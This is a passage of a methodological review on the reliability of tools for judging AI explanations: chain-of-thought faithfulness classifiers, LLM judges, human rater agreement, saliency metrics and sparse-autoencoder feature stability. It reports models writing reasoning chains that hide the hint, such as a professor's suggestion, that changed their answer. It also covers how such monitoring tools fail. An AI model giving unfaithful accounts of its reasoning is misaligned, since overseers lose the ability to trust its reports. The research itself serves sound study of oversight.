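The choice of classifier also changed which models looked most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 under the pipeline, at 98.9%, but seventh under Sonnet, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The two rankings correlated at 0.67, but with only 12 models the 95% interval was wide, from 0.16 to 0.90. Much of Qwen's drop came from sycophancy hints. In Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the companion study that produced the chains, Sonnet accepted only 24.2% of Qwen's chains for these hints, compared with 96.4% for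 grader hints.

### One construct or several?

Young argues that the classifiers measured different constructs. The text patterns detected whether a chain mentioned the hint, while Sonnet judged whether the chain depended on it. Suppose a model writes that the professor suggested B, then analyses the chemistry and also arrives at B. The patterns count this as an acknowledgement, but Sonnet does not, because the reason given for B is the chemistry.

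This is convincing for sycophancy. A chain can hardly give the professor's opinion as its reason without mentioning the professor, so almost every chain that passes the dependence test also passes the mention test. The disagreement would therefore be one-sided even if both classifiers applied their own definitions perfectly.

The design of the pipeline adds to the effect. In the companion study, Young explains that any chain that matched a pattern was counted as faithful, and only the rest went to the panel of language models. If the published rates are right, pattern matching alone classified 96.8% of the sycophancy chains as faithful, and the panel added half a percentage point. The panel received the same prompt as Sonnet, with instructions to judge whether the hint was "load-bearing". The kappa of 0.06 therefore mostly measures agreement between pattern matching and a language model,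 and two language models that both read every chain might agree much more.

The other hint types are harder to interpret. With metadata hints, Sonnet sometimes accepted a vague phrase such as "expected format" as a reference to the answer key, while the patterns did not. The patterns may have missed real references, or Sonnet may have read the phrases too generously. With grader hints, the two-way disagreement could come from random error, different definitions or both. Young ran each classifier once and had no human labels, so the data can't distinguish between these explanations. Rerunning Sonnet on the same chains would show how often its verdicts change. Asking every judge separately whether the chain mentions the hint and whether it relies on it would show how much disagreement remains when they all use the same definition.

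It is also somewhat unclear which chains belong in the test. Young ran each question once without a hint and once with each hint, so some models may have switched to the hinted answer by chance. A chain that dismisses the hint could then be accurate. But if the hint did cause the switch, a chain that mentions the hint and describes the answer as independent of it is misleading, and counting it as faithful is generous.

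When researchers know the right verdict, they can separate a judge's accuracy from its threshold for objecting. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, planted one illogical step in each of 450 correct mathematical solutions, then showed three models either the planted step or the original. DeepSeek-V3.1 caught 94.7% of the planted errors and GPT-4.1 caught 82.7%, but DeepSeek also rejected 29.6% of the correct steps, while GPT-4.1 rejected 11.4%. DeepSeek was readier to object, so its higher detection rate doesn't show that it was better at telling good steps from bad. The third model, o4-mini, caught 92.0% of the errors and rejected 10.4% of the correct steps. It did better than GPT-4.1 on both measures, which a difference in threshold alone can't explain.

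Graded scores can serve a similar purpose when there are no known answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026) had models score 517 coding attempts and split each judge's scores at that judge's own median, so every judge accepted about half the attempts. The judges still disagreed, and the paper concludes that they differed about which attempts were better as well as about the cutoff for accepting one.

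### Agreement between people

Human labels are the usual standard for checking an automatic judge, but people also disagree about faithfulness. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) report kappas of 0.81 to 0.97 between two experts who labelled more than 1,000 chains. However, the experts discussed cases where they disagreed or had low confidence, checked each other's labels, and discarded any case they could not resolve. These kappas show that two experts can reach a consensus. Measuring how well they agree without discussion would require the labels from their first, independent round.

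Other studies suggest that independent agreement is much lower. In *Learning How to Cube* (2026), two experts sorted 50 reasoning traces by their main problem-solving strategy and agreed with a kappa of 0.37. In *SpatialChain* (2026), a paper on reasoning about images, human ratings of faithfulness agreed at 0.443. A model judge agreed with individual people at 0.488 and with their consensus at 0.574. As with essay grades, a judge can exceed the agreement between people, though the paper treats that agreement as the ceiling for any rater.

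Raters agree more when the question is narrower. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), raters judged only whether a model's answer was consistent with its own chain of thought. A model judge matched the human majority on 551 of 600 examples (kappa = 0.81). Judging consistency doesn't require guessing what caused the answer, so it doesn't fully measure faithfulness.

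### When each person is consistent but people disagree

In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) studied how ordinary users rate explanations. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the model's output. For example, the model would have classified a mushroom as edible if the mushroom had smelled different. The 167 participants each rated 12 of the 85 explanations on five four-point scales: whether the model's prediction seemed accurate, and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying.

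Liedeker and colleagues report that the intraclass correlation was low for a single rater and higher but still modest for the average of about 24 raters per explanation, though they do not give the values. Yet Cronbach's alpha across the five scales was 0.88, and a single component accounted for 74.1% of the variance in the ratings.

These results are compatible because the coefficients treat different things as error. Suppose the variance of one rating on one scale has the following invented components:

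| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Some explanations are better than others | 0.06 |
| Some people give better ratings to everything | 0.29 |
| A person likes or dislikes a particular explanation | 0.25 |
| The rating differs from that person's ratings on the other scales | 0.40 |

When one person rates one explanation on two scales, the ratings share the first three components, so they correlate at 0.60. Across individual ratings, Cronbach's alpha for five scales is 5 × 0.60 / (1 + 4 × 0.60) = 0.88. Two people's ratings of the same explanation share only the 0.06 component. Averaging the five scales reduces the last component to 0.08, so one person's average rating has a reliability of 0.06/0.68, or 0.09. Averaging these ratings across 24 people raises the reliability to 0.70.

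A person who likes an explanation may call it clear, plausible and satisfying, while someone else calls it none of these. The high alpha supports combining the five scales into one score, as Liedeker and colleagues did, but it isn't evidence that people agree about the explanations.

The same applies to a model that grades explanations against a checklist. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) calculated the version of Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no items on verdicts from Claude Haiku 4.5. It was 0.522, compared with 0.523 for error-free verdicts on the same texts, even though the judge marked 10.4% of absent points as present and 0.1% of present points as absent. With a single judge, no coefficient calculated across checklist items can separate the judge's errors from the properties of the texts.

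### When to average

Averaging raters' scores is legitimate when the raters answer the same question, their errors are independent, and the claim is about the average of such raters. A designer who wants to know how satisfying the typical user finds an explanation can average the ratings in Liedeker and colleagues' study. But the average doesn't show whether users disagree. An explanation that half the users rate 1 and half rate 4 has the same mean as one that users split evenly between 2 and 3. If experts and novices rate an explanation differently, the designer may need a separate one for each group.

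Repeated scoring by one judge is no substitute for scoring by several. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), which scores model outputs for misalignment, reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.627 between two judges, just below a conventional minimum of 0.667. As partial reassurance, the paper cites one judge's near-perfect consistency across reruns (intraclass correlation of 0.977). That consistency rules out random error within that judge as the main cause of the disagreement, which makes a stable difference between the judges more likely. But averaging scores from several judges can't remove an error they all share, such as the tendency of all three models in *C2-Faith* to overrate incomplete reasoning.

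Disagreement is informative when its cause can be identified. In *SpatialChain*, the judge penalised chains that reached the right answer without using the annotated relations between objects, while people who saw only the image found such chains reasonable. The two had different evidence, and averaging their ratings would hide this. A researcher could instead give both the same evidence and see whether they still disagree.

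The classifiers' different definitions are also a reason not to average their rates. For Young's sycophancy hints, the mean of the pipeline and Sonnet rates is 75.6%, which is neither the share of chains that mention the professor nor the share that rely on the professor's opinion. Young recommends reporting the range across classifiers. A range shows that the figure depends on the method, but it can also suggest that one true rate lies inside it. Separate rates for mention and reliance would be clearer. Young has published each classifier's label for every chain, so other researchers can choose the definition that fits their claim and check the disputed cases.

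## Do different metrics of explanation quality measure the same thing?

Many faithfulness metrics don't need a rater. A program deletes part of the input or chain of thought and records how much the model's output changes. If several of these metrics measure the same property, they should be internally consistent, meaning that explanations that score well on one should tend to score well on the others.

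### An early test on saliency maps

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, made an early attempt to apply psychometric reliability to such metrics. They trained one image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, and explained its predictions on 10,000 test images with four saliency methods. As a baseline they added an edge detector, which outlines the objects in an image without using the classifier at all. They scored every map with three metrics:

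- Most relevant first: delete up to 100 pixels, starting with those the map rates highest, and average the drop in the classifier's confidence. A good map should produce a large drop.
- Least relevant first: start with the pixels the map rates lowest. A good map should produce a small drop.
- Correlation: delete one pixel at a time and correlate the drop in confidence with the pixel's rating.

To delete a pixel, they set it to either the dataset's average colour or a random colour. The table shows how the metrics correlated across images, using the average colour in every column except the last, which uses random colours. We reversed the sign wherever "least relevant first" appears, so a positive number always means that two metrics agree.

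| Maps from | Correlation and most relevant first | Correlation and least relevant first | Most and least relevant first | Most relevant first, average and random colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.34 | 0.11 | −0.28 | 0.62 |
| Gradient × input | 0.11 | 0.14 | −0.53 | 0.71 |
| SHAP | 0.00 | 0.09 | −0.77 | 0.77 |
| Deep Taylor | 0.24 | 0.22 | −0.16 | 0.58 |
| Edge detector | 0.17 | 0.09 | −0.11 | 0.57 |

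The correlation metric agreed only weakly with the two deletion metrics, which disagreed with each other for every method. Some of the disagreement between the deletion metrics may come from the images rather than the maps. If the classifier quickly loses confidence in an image no matter which pixels are deleted, its confidence drops sharply under both deletion orders, which is a good score on one metric and a bad score on the other. Subtracting each image's drop under random deletion from both scores would show how much disagreement remains.

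The averages over all images conflict too. When the least relevant pixels were replaced first, the edge detector was among the best methods, even though its maps contain no information about the classifier. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that this order favours maps that outline edges. Such maps give low ratings to large blocks of plain colour, and replacing those blocks with the average colour removes little that the classifier needs. The averages had very narrow confidence intervals, so the conflict isn't due to which images happened to be chosen.

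### Are images raters?

In their analogy, the classifier is the person being tested, the saliency methods are the tests, and each image is a rater who ranks the methods. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.04 to 0.48, depending on the metric and the settings. They conclude that a metric's ranking of the methods on a new image is largely unpredictable.

That is correct for a single image, but the analogy can mislead because raters judge the same object, whereas each image here has its own set of maps. If the claim is that SHAP is generally more faithful than deep Taylor, the methods are more like students taking an exam and the images are more like its questions. The total score can be reliable even when individual questions agree poorly. Alpha for rankings is roughly the reliability of one image's ranking, so by the Spearman–Brown formula even an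 alpha of 0.04 gives a reliability of 0.81 for the average over 100 images and above 0.99 for 10,000. The problem with the overall rankings is that each metric produces a precise ranking, but the rankings differ between metrics.

If the claim is about which individual maps to trust, the units of analysis are the images, as they are when Tomsett and colleagues correlate the metrics. Differences between images can then be real. For example, maps of frogs generally scored better than maps of other classes on the most-relevant-first metric and worse on the least-relevant-first metric. To separate real differences from error, a researcher has to score each map more than once.

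Alpha also depends on which methods are compared. In the test with 100 deletions, most relevant first, and average colours, including the edge detector raised alpha from 0.37 to 0.48 because that method consistently ranked low.

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, also treated images as raters and found higher agreement. They built mosaics of four pictures, two of them from a target class, and measured how much of a map's positive importance fell on those two. Alpha for this metric reached 0.88 on mosaics of cats and sports cars and 0.71 on a broad range of classes with ResNet50. With a smaller network, VGG11, it stayed below 0.6.

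Fresz and colleagues added metrics that also use negative importance, and these ranked the methods differently. One method, B-cos, scored high on precision but near zero on specificity because it assigned almost no negative importance. They checked this by eye and did not calculate a coefficient across metrics. Calculating one would require care because two of their seven metrics are the complements of two others. For example, the false-negative rate is 1 minus sensitivity, so the two agree perfectly by construction once they are scored in the same direction.

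### Randomness in the metrics

Tomsett and colleagues call test-retest reliability irrelevant because they apply deterministic saliency methods to a fixed network. But some of the metrics they were evaluating had random steps. One way of deleting pixels replaced them with random colours, and the correlation metric used 100 pixels chosen at random from the 1,024 in each image.

The average correlation was near zero for every method. When the true correlation is near zero, an estimate from 100 pixels has a standard error of about 0.10. If the true values varied between images with a standard deviation of 0.10, half the variance in the scores would be noise, and many images would rank differently if the scores were recalculated from a different 100 pixels.

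Random colours also coincided with lower agreement. Without the edge detector, alpha for the most-relevant-first order fell from 0.37 to 0.13 at 100 deletions. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that the random colours may have added noise. A retest with new colours could measure this noise. Noise can't fully explain the change, though, because alpha for the least-relevant-first order rose from 0.23 to 0.28.

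A retrained copy of the classifier counts as a replicate when the goal is to advise which saliency method suits this type of network, and a study of one network can't show whether its ranking of methods would repeat. The copy isn't a replicate for a claim about one deployed classifier, because a faithful map should change when the classifier changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review, cites the 2019 study by Tomsett and colleagues as showing that popular faithfulness metrics correlate weakly, but they describe their results as an illustration of what can go wrong, not as a general finding.

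### Noise or several properties?

Weak correlations between metrics have two possible explanations. The metrics may measure one property with a lot of noise, or they may measure different properties precisely. In this invented example, both produce an observed correlation of 0.40:

| | True-score correlation | Reliability of each metric | Observed correlation | Observed correlation, five replicates averaged |
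|---|---|---|---|---|
| One property, noisy metrics | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| Different properties, precise metrics | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

Metrics of explanation quality can disagree because they are noisy or because they measure different properties. Applying each metric several times to the same explanations and averaging the results helps distinguish these causes. Averaging brings the metrics into agreement if noise is the problem, but changes little if they measure different properties.

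In *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) measured how reliable their metrics were before measuring how well they agreed. A concept in their study is a pattern in a model's activations, such as an SAE feature or a single neuron. They measured a concept's faithfulness by removing it from the activations, or strengthening it slightly, and recording the change in the model's output. They measured its readability by how similar its associated words were in meaning. The main experiment used 200 concepts from Pythia-70M, a small language model.

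Each metric was run twice, and its scores were also compared across ten batches of text using Cronbach's alpha, with a minimum of 0.9. Four metrics failed. An autointerpretability score was the only metric that varied when rerun, and the other three were inconsistent across batches. The 0.9 minimum applies to the total of ten batches, so a metric that barely passed would have a reliability of about 0.47 on a single batch. Three people also rated the concepts for readability, and Kendall's tau between their rankings was 0.72 to 0.81.

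The faithfulness metrics that passed agreed with each other at a tau of about 0.5 on average. For normally distributed scores, this corresponds to an ordinary correlation of 0.71, and correcting for reliabilities of 0.9 raises it only to 0.79. The metrics therefore have a good deal in common, and noise between batches explains little of their disagreement. They agreed much less with the readability metrics, with a tau between 0 and 0.3.

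The faithfulness metrics may agree partly because they use similar methods. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix, which shows whether scores agree because they measure the same property or because they use the same technique. In Li and colleagues' matrix, metrics agreed more when they changed the concept in the same way or recorded the change in output in the same way. The average of 0.5 therefore overstates the agreement between metrics that differ in both respects.

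### How precise metrics can disagree

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that standard criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency is high if the features named in an explanation alone are enough to preserve the model's output, while comprehensiveness is high if deleting those features changes the output.

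Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict. Suppose a model approves a loan if the applicant has either a good income and a steady job, or large savings and valuable collateral. One applicant meets all four conditions. An explanation that names income and job is sufficient, since those two would secure approval alone. But it isn't comprehensive, because without them the model would still approve the loan on savings and collateral. An explanation that names income and savings is comprehensive but not sufficient, because removing those two blocks both routes to approval, but they aren't enough for approval on their own. This example has no measurement error, so more replicates would not resolve the disagreement.

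Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is one general requirement that leaves several choices open, such as which changes to the input to compare. In their view, the purpose of the explanation has to justify those choices. An applicant who wants to know what secured the approval might prefer the first explanation, while an auditor who wants to know what could have reversed it might prefer the second. The proof does not show how often such reversals happen in practice.

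Some recent evidence suggests that metrics do not always disagree. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) applied 17 metrics to 13 explanation methods for models that process documents, and found moderate to strong agreement among several of the faithfulness metrics. It identifies monotonicity and infidelity as unreliable. In psychometric terms, disagreement with other metrics would not be enough to show that a metric is unreliable, because a reliable metric that measures something else can also disagree with them.

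*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) also uses infidelity. It proposes a new metric and compares that metric's ranking of four explanation methods with the rankings from established metrics. The paper reports average rank correlations of 0.452 with the faithfulness correlation metric and 0.433 with infidelity. Lower infidelity is better, so unless the sign was reversed beforehand, the second figure means the two metrics disagree.

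### Metrics for chains of thought

Metrics for chains of thought usually measure whether changing the chain or the model changes the answer. Zaman and Srivastava applied two of these to chains that had failed the hint test because they did not mention a hint that changed the answer. The filler test replaces the chain with an ellipsis. The unlearning test trains the model to forget the content of one reasoning step at a time, and counts the chain as faithful if forgetting at least one step changes the answer. Of the Llama-3.2-3B chains that the unlearning test could assess, it rated at least half as faithful on every task and with every hint.

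This shows that a chain can fail one test and pass another, but not how strongly the tests are related. To measure that, we would also need to know how often chains that mention the hint pass the unlearning test. If that rate is also about half, the two tests are unrelated, but if it is 95%, they are related and have different thresholds.

Zaman and Srivastava also provide evidence on the reliability of the hint test. They sampled up to 128 chains per question and estimated the chance that at least one of 16 would mention the hint. For Gemma-3-4B and a hint attributed to a professor, this chance was close to 90%. They interpret the increase with more samples as a sign that many chains are incomplete, not unfaithful. But the chance would also be close to 90% if every chain had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, whatever the question. The hint test would then have zero reliability across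 questions, and its result on one chain per question could not predict the average result of any other test. The individual samples would show whether chains mention the hint more often for some questions than for others.

Agreement is much higher when metrics share a method. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) scored the same changes to chains of thought in three ways, and all pairs of scores correlated at 0.67 or more. Two of the scores used the same change in the answer's probability, one of them on a logarithmic scale, so they ranked the chains almost identically. Since all three scores come from the same altered chain, they also share any error the alteration introduced.

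Metrics that assess explanations in different ways can agree only slightly more often than chance. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap between the SAE features active when a model answers directly and those active when it answers after a chain of thought. They then removed the shared features and measured how far the answer's probability fell. Among cases with above-median overlap, 54% also had an above-median fall, compared with about 50% expected by chance. They had expected the two metrics to differ, because overlap shows only that features are active both times, not that the answer depends on them.

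### Training on one metric and testing on another

In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model to score higher on one metric also raises its scores on others. They sampled several chains per question, scored them with one metric, and trained the model to produce chains like the highest-scoring ones. Their four main metrics cut the chain short, insert a mistake, replace the chain with filler, or paraphrase it. The answer should change in the first three cases and stay the same in the fourth.

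Training on one of these metrics improved another in 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on a second. Random effects would produce about 36 improvements on each. Some of the shared improvement may be unrelated to faithfulness, because on the first dataset the models also became more accurate at the task in every setting.

Noise is a poor explanation for one disagreement between metrics. When Sun and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the inserted-mistake metric, its score on that metric rose from 0.097 to 0.191, while its score for cutting the chain short stayed at about 0.12. If the inserted-mistake metric were mostly noise, the chains selected for training would have scored high mainly by luck, and training on them should have had little effect. The metric evidently measures something stable that cutting the chain short does not. Training on the filler metric, in contrast,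 raised the scores on all three metrics that require the answer to change.

The paraphrasing metric was the least consistent with the others. Its scores got worse in 8 of 12 settings when the model was trained on inserted mistakes. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model scores well on paraphrasing by ignoring harmless changes but scores well on the other metrics by reacting to changes, so training for one can lower scores on the other.

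Factor analysis could test this explanation. It estimates how many underlying variables are needed to explain the correlations between metrics. If Sun and colleagues are right, the metrics that reward reacting to changes should form one factor, and those that reward ignoring harmless changes should form another. The test would need several metrics of each kind, because if paraphrasing were the only metric for a factor, the factor could not be separated from the peculiarities of that metric. It would also need hundreds of chains and repeated scores for each, so that a noisy metric is not mistaken for a separate property. If two factors remained after correcting for reliability, a model would need two faithfulness scores, because an average could stay the same while one property improved and the other got worse.

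## Do interpretability tools give the same result when they are rerun?

Rerunning an interpretability tool can change the scores it gives to parts of the model, or which parts it picks out. Researchers have measured both problems in sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

### From a feature to a score

The autointerpretability pipeline that van der Ben and colleagues examined has four steps:

1. Run 10,000 short texts through the language model and record how strongly the feature activates.
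2. Select ten texts on which it activates most strongly.
3. Show them to a language model, the explainer, which describes the feature in a sentence or two.
4. Give the description and a set of texts to another model, the scorer, and compare its judgements with the actual activations.

The last step used four metrics. For simulation, the scorer predicts how strongly the feature activates, and the score is the correlation with the real values. For detection, it sorts texts into those that activate the feature and those that don't. For fuzzing, it judges whether the marked words in a text are the ones that activate the feature. For purity, it rates how clearly each text expresses the description, and the score is high if the feature activates most strongly on the texts that express it clearly.

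Van der Ben and colleagues applied the pipeline to SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with about 160 to 270 features per experiment. They changed one choice at a time: the corpus (one of two web text collections, Wikipedia, or computer code), the random draw of ten texts from a feature's top 100, the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini), and the wording of the description. The table gives the intraclass correlation (ICC) for each choice, with Pythia first and Apertus second.

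| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw of texts (5) | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Corpus (4) | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Explainer (2) | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording (4) | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Simulation scores were reliable across wordings but not across draws because the scorer applied all four wordings to the same texts, whereas each new draw changed the texts. Any peculiarity of the texts in one draw affected the scores for all four wordings, so it counted as true score. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly the same description, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Comparing the descriptions would not have revealed the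 variation in scores.

The reliability across wordings may also be somewhat overstated, because Gemini Flash both wrote the paraphrases and scored them. When GPT-4o mini wrote the paraphrases for Pythia, the ICC for simulation was still 0.80, but the ICC for purity fell from 0.65 to 0.46.

Fuzzing had low reliability even across wordings, which van der Ben and colleagues take as a sign that it responds to surface phrasing. Restriction of range is another likely cause. Fuzzing scores on Apertus averaged between 0.51 and 0.53, where guessing would score 0.50, so there were few real differences between features for the ICC to detect.

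### Why the scores changed between draws

The negative ICCs arose because average scores shifted between draws, although they were stable across most other conditions. On Pythia, the average simulation score was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. Such a shift lowers ICC(1,1), the coefficient in the top row of the table, but not ICC(3,1). We estimate from the published averages and standard deviations that ICC(3,1) is about 0.12 for both simulation and purity on Pythia, and about 0.04 for simulation and 0.01 for purity on Apertus, assuming that every feature had a score in every draw. Reliability is therefore very low even without the shift.

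The shift is larger than expected if the pipeline had drawn texts independently for each feature. Chance differences would then have averaged out over more than 200 features, and the averages would have differed by only a few hundredths. The five averages also came in the same order on both language models, for simulation and for purity. Something in each draw must have been common to all features, such as a random seed that selected the same positions in every feature's top 100. In that case, drawing texts separately for each feature would remove most of the shift.

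Testing each feature on too few texts could explain much of the remaining noise. Van der Ben and colleagues define simulation as a correlation across individual words, but in their published prompt they ask the scorer for one number per text. If the correlation is across 20 texts, as many as they use for detection, its standard error is about 0.22. Scores within a single draw on Pythia had a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.35 across features, so sampling error could account for much of that spread. Using more texts per feature would reduce this error. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a researcher starting from a reliability of 0.12 would need to average about 29 draws to reach 0.80.

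Low reliability matters most to researchers who select individual features, for example to study by hand or to steer a model. On Pythia, the ten features with the highest simulation scores in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another at 0.82 times the rate expected by chance, or about one shared feature for every three pairs of lists. Across wordings, two lists shared about seven of their ten features. For detection, ties make the overlap harder to interpret. The published example scores take only a few values, such as 0.60 and 0.65, so which features make the top ten can depend on how the software orders equal scores.

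### Does this undermine comparisons between SAE designs?

Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that pipeline choices account for more variance in scores than SAE design, so differences between papers may come from the pipeline. They support this with the following percentages of variance, again with Pythia first and Apertus second.

| Metric | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | SAE design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
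| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

These percentages come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives different ones, such as 59% instead of 50% for the effect of the draw on simulation scores for Pythia. Each row adds up to about 100%, which leaves no percentage for differences between features, even though the paper's statistical model includes them.

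The paper's test also compares the sum of four pipeline components with a single component for SAE design. If all five were equal, the pipeline would account for 80% of their combined variance and SAE design for 20%. When the components are compared individually for detection on Apertus, SAE design accounts for more variance than the explainer or the wording, and almost as much as the draw.

A more basic problem is that the variance percentages seem to include noise in the scores of individual features. This noise largely cancels out when SAE designs are compared by their averages over about 250 features. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average has a standard error of only 0.02. On Apertus, the average detection score differed by at most 0.005 between draws and by 0.08 between SAE designs, yet the draw has the larger share of variance. Features in one SAE have no counterparts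 in another, so the component for SAE design can only reflect differences in averages.

Shifts in the average score are a more serious threat. On Pythia, the average simulation score was 0.71 on the Pile, the web text used to train the SAE, and 0.57 on computer code. The averages for the three SAE designs ranged from 0.60 to 0.76. If one paper scores its SAE on the Pile and another scores a different SAE on code, the corpus alone could produce a gap nearly as large as the one between the best and worst designs. Scoring both SAEs on the same corpus cancels out any shift common to both. The comparison would still be misleading if one design lost more than the other on a new corpus, but the paper reporting these scores had no experiment that varied both design and corpus.

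The published averages further support the paper's warning. In the comparison of SAE designs on Apertus, BatchTopK averaged 0.70 on detection and Matryoshka averaged 0.62. We calculate this difference as 0.7 standard deviations, although the paper describes all such differences on Apertus as small. But in the experiment on explainers, the same BatchTopK SAE averaged only 0.62 on detection, apparently with the same corpus and explainer. Its simulation average also changed, from 0.51 in the comparison of designs, where Matryoshka averaged 0.68, to 0.67 in the experiment on explainers. Chance differences between the samples of features would be about 0.03, so some unreported difference between the experiments mattered as much as the SAE design.

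Differences between corpora can also reflect what a feature responds to. One Pythia feature received a description about bacteria and infections on the Pile and one about computer viruses on code, with high simulation scores on both (0.87 and 0.79). The feature may respond to a broad idea of infection, and testing it on only one corpus would have missed part of its meaning. But the highest-scoring features changed just as much between draws from a single corpus, so specialisation isn't needed to explain why they change from corpus to corpus. A researcher would need several draws from each corpus to separate differences between corpora from variation between draws.

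### Matching parts before comparing them

So far the feature has stayed the same while its score varied. But when researchers retrain a network, they first have to decide which part of the new network corresponds to which part of the old one.

Li and Ni trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on the same images with different random seeds. Just before its output, the classifier represents each image as a list of numbers. With images as the units, the value at one position in the list as the score, and training runs as the replicates, the average reliability was 0.003, so the networks appeared to have learned nothing in common.

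However, the positions in the list are largely arbitrary. One network might store an object's size in the first position and its brightness in the second, while another stores them the other way round. The two lists contain the same information, but their first positions won't correlate if size and brightness are unrelated. If the second network instead stored the sum of size and brightness in one position and their difference in the other, no reordering would make the lists match.

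Li and Ni therefore used Procrustes alignment, which finds the rotation that brings one network's representations as close as possible to the other's. They fitted the rotation on half of the test images and measured reliability on the other half, so that fitting noise could not create agreement. Reliability rose to 0.813. The networks had learned similar structure, but a statement about "dimension 17" of one network does not apply to dimension 17 of another.

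### Do the same SAE features return?

Unlike retraining a classifier, retraining an SAE leaves the language model it describes unchanged, so any difference between two SAEs comes from the method.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it activates, and a decoder direction, which determines what it adds to the reconstruction. They paired the features of two SAEs one-to-one to maximize average similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings paired it with the same feature and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

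By this definition, two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, with about 32,000 features each, shared 42% of their features. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

The threshold of 0.7 is fairly lenient, since it allows an angle of about 45 degrees between two directions, but it is still far above chance. In the 768-dimensional space of Pythia-160M's activations, the closest of 32,000 random directions to a given direction would typically have a cosine of only about 0.16.

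Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One was described as responding to definite articles and other common words in legal language, with a detection score of 0.91, while its closest partner in the other SAE responded to punctuation and short connecting words. Paulo and Belrose selected this pair for its contrast, so it isn't typical. They conclude that an SAE offers a useful way to divide up a model's activations, rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. This weakens any safety argument that relies on failing to find a feature, such as one related to lying, because a second SAE trained on the same model might contain it.

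Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found higher consistency when they trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 for *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. On average, a feature from one SAE reappeared in about 75% of the others. The two studies used different language models and SAEs of different sizes, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, so this result doesn't contradict the 42% for Pythia.

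Their main finding is that stability differs greatly between features. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. If we score each feature by whether it reappears in one other SAE, these percentages imply that the score's reliability is at least roughly 0.4. Averaging the score over five other SAEs would raise its reliability to at least 0.77, so researchers would not need to train 96 SAEs to learn which features are stable.

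The type of SAE also matters. The table compares several types on GPT-2. "Active features" is the number of features in use at any one time, and "variance explained" measures how well the SAE reconstructs the model's activations.

| SAE type | Active features | Variance explained | Features in at least 95% of runs | Features in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
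| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 0.876 | 72% | 2.8% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 3.8% |

ReLU SAEs, an older type, are the most stable, as Paulo and Belrose also found, but they reconstruct the activations less accurately. Choosing an SAE on stability alone would therefore favour a poorer description of the model. JumpReLU matched the best TopK reconstruction with fewer unstable features, though it used more features at a time. In the main TopK setting, longer training reduced the share of unstable features until it levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

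Unstable features also seem to matter less to the model's output. They were active at only 0.18% of text positions, compared with 0.44% for stable features, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the unstable features still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing the stable ones. The descriptions of unstable features more often concerned word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

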